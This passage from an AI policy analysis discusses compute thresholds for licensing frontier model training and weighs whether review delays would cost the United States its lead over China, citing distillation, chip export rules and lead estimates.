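A fixed compute threshold also exempts increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run just under the threshold would match the performance that required eight times as much compute two years earlier.

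An authority could count all the compute that goes into a model, including post-training and the runs that produced its training data. The November rule's treatment of linked data centres is a precedent for adding up separate pieces. Counting all the compute would catch more evasion but bring in many more applications, unless one licence could cover a planned series of post-training runs. The authority could also require a new review whenever a model passed a set capability test, however little compute it had used, but the model would already exist by the time of the review.

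### What China would gain

American politicians often object that AI regulation would help China. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to win is to "outrace them in innovation", and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warning that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. The same concern was one reason the voluntary federal review was cut from 90 days to 30.

The danger depends on the size of the American lead. The most specific estimate is still a year-old one of around six months. If licensing delayed two American runs a year by one month each and Chinese developers carried on as before, that lead would last about three years. A six-month delay to a single run could eliminate it.

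Chinese developers would not necessarily carry on as before, since Lifland and colleagues expect slower American progress to leave them less to copy or steal. If s is the share of the American slowdown that passes on to China, then

lead lost = (1 − s) × delay

With s at one half, the lead in the one-month example would last six years instead of three.

Chinese companies seem to learn a great deal from American models. Their main method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation brings Chinese developers faster and larger gains than they would make alone, and that once one succeeds, the others can freely copy it.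 Z.AI's delayed release is more direct evidence, because the delay came when answers from American models became harder to collect.

But the effect probably shrinks as the gap closes, because a company that has caught up has nothing better to copy. Chinese developers could also continue to learn from existing American models while new American runs waited for review. So s may be fairly high at first and fall towards zero as the American lead disappears, which is when the United States would most need it to be high.

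The November chip rule may matter more than either argument. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed people familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects this to become a year or more if the rule cuts off all its overseas computing. In that case, each model would be delayed by at least six months, compared with zero to eight weeks for an American developer under the twelve-week review. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially from that policy, but a lead of that size would leave room for thorough reviews.

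China may not be trying to build the most advanced models first. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of following one or two years behind the best American models and putting AI to use faster, in robots, drones and missiles. If so, a few weeks of American delay would matter less than how quickly each country adopted the technology. That could change if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would soon speed up its own development.

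The AI Futures Project does not think slower American models alone would solve the problem. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. A fixed review period would fit that plan poorly, because how long the United States could delay without losing would change with every Chinese release.
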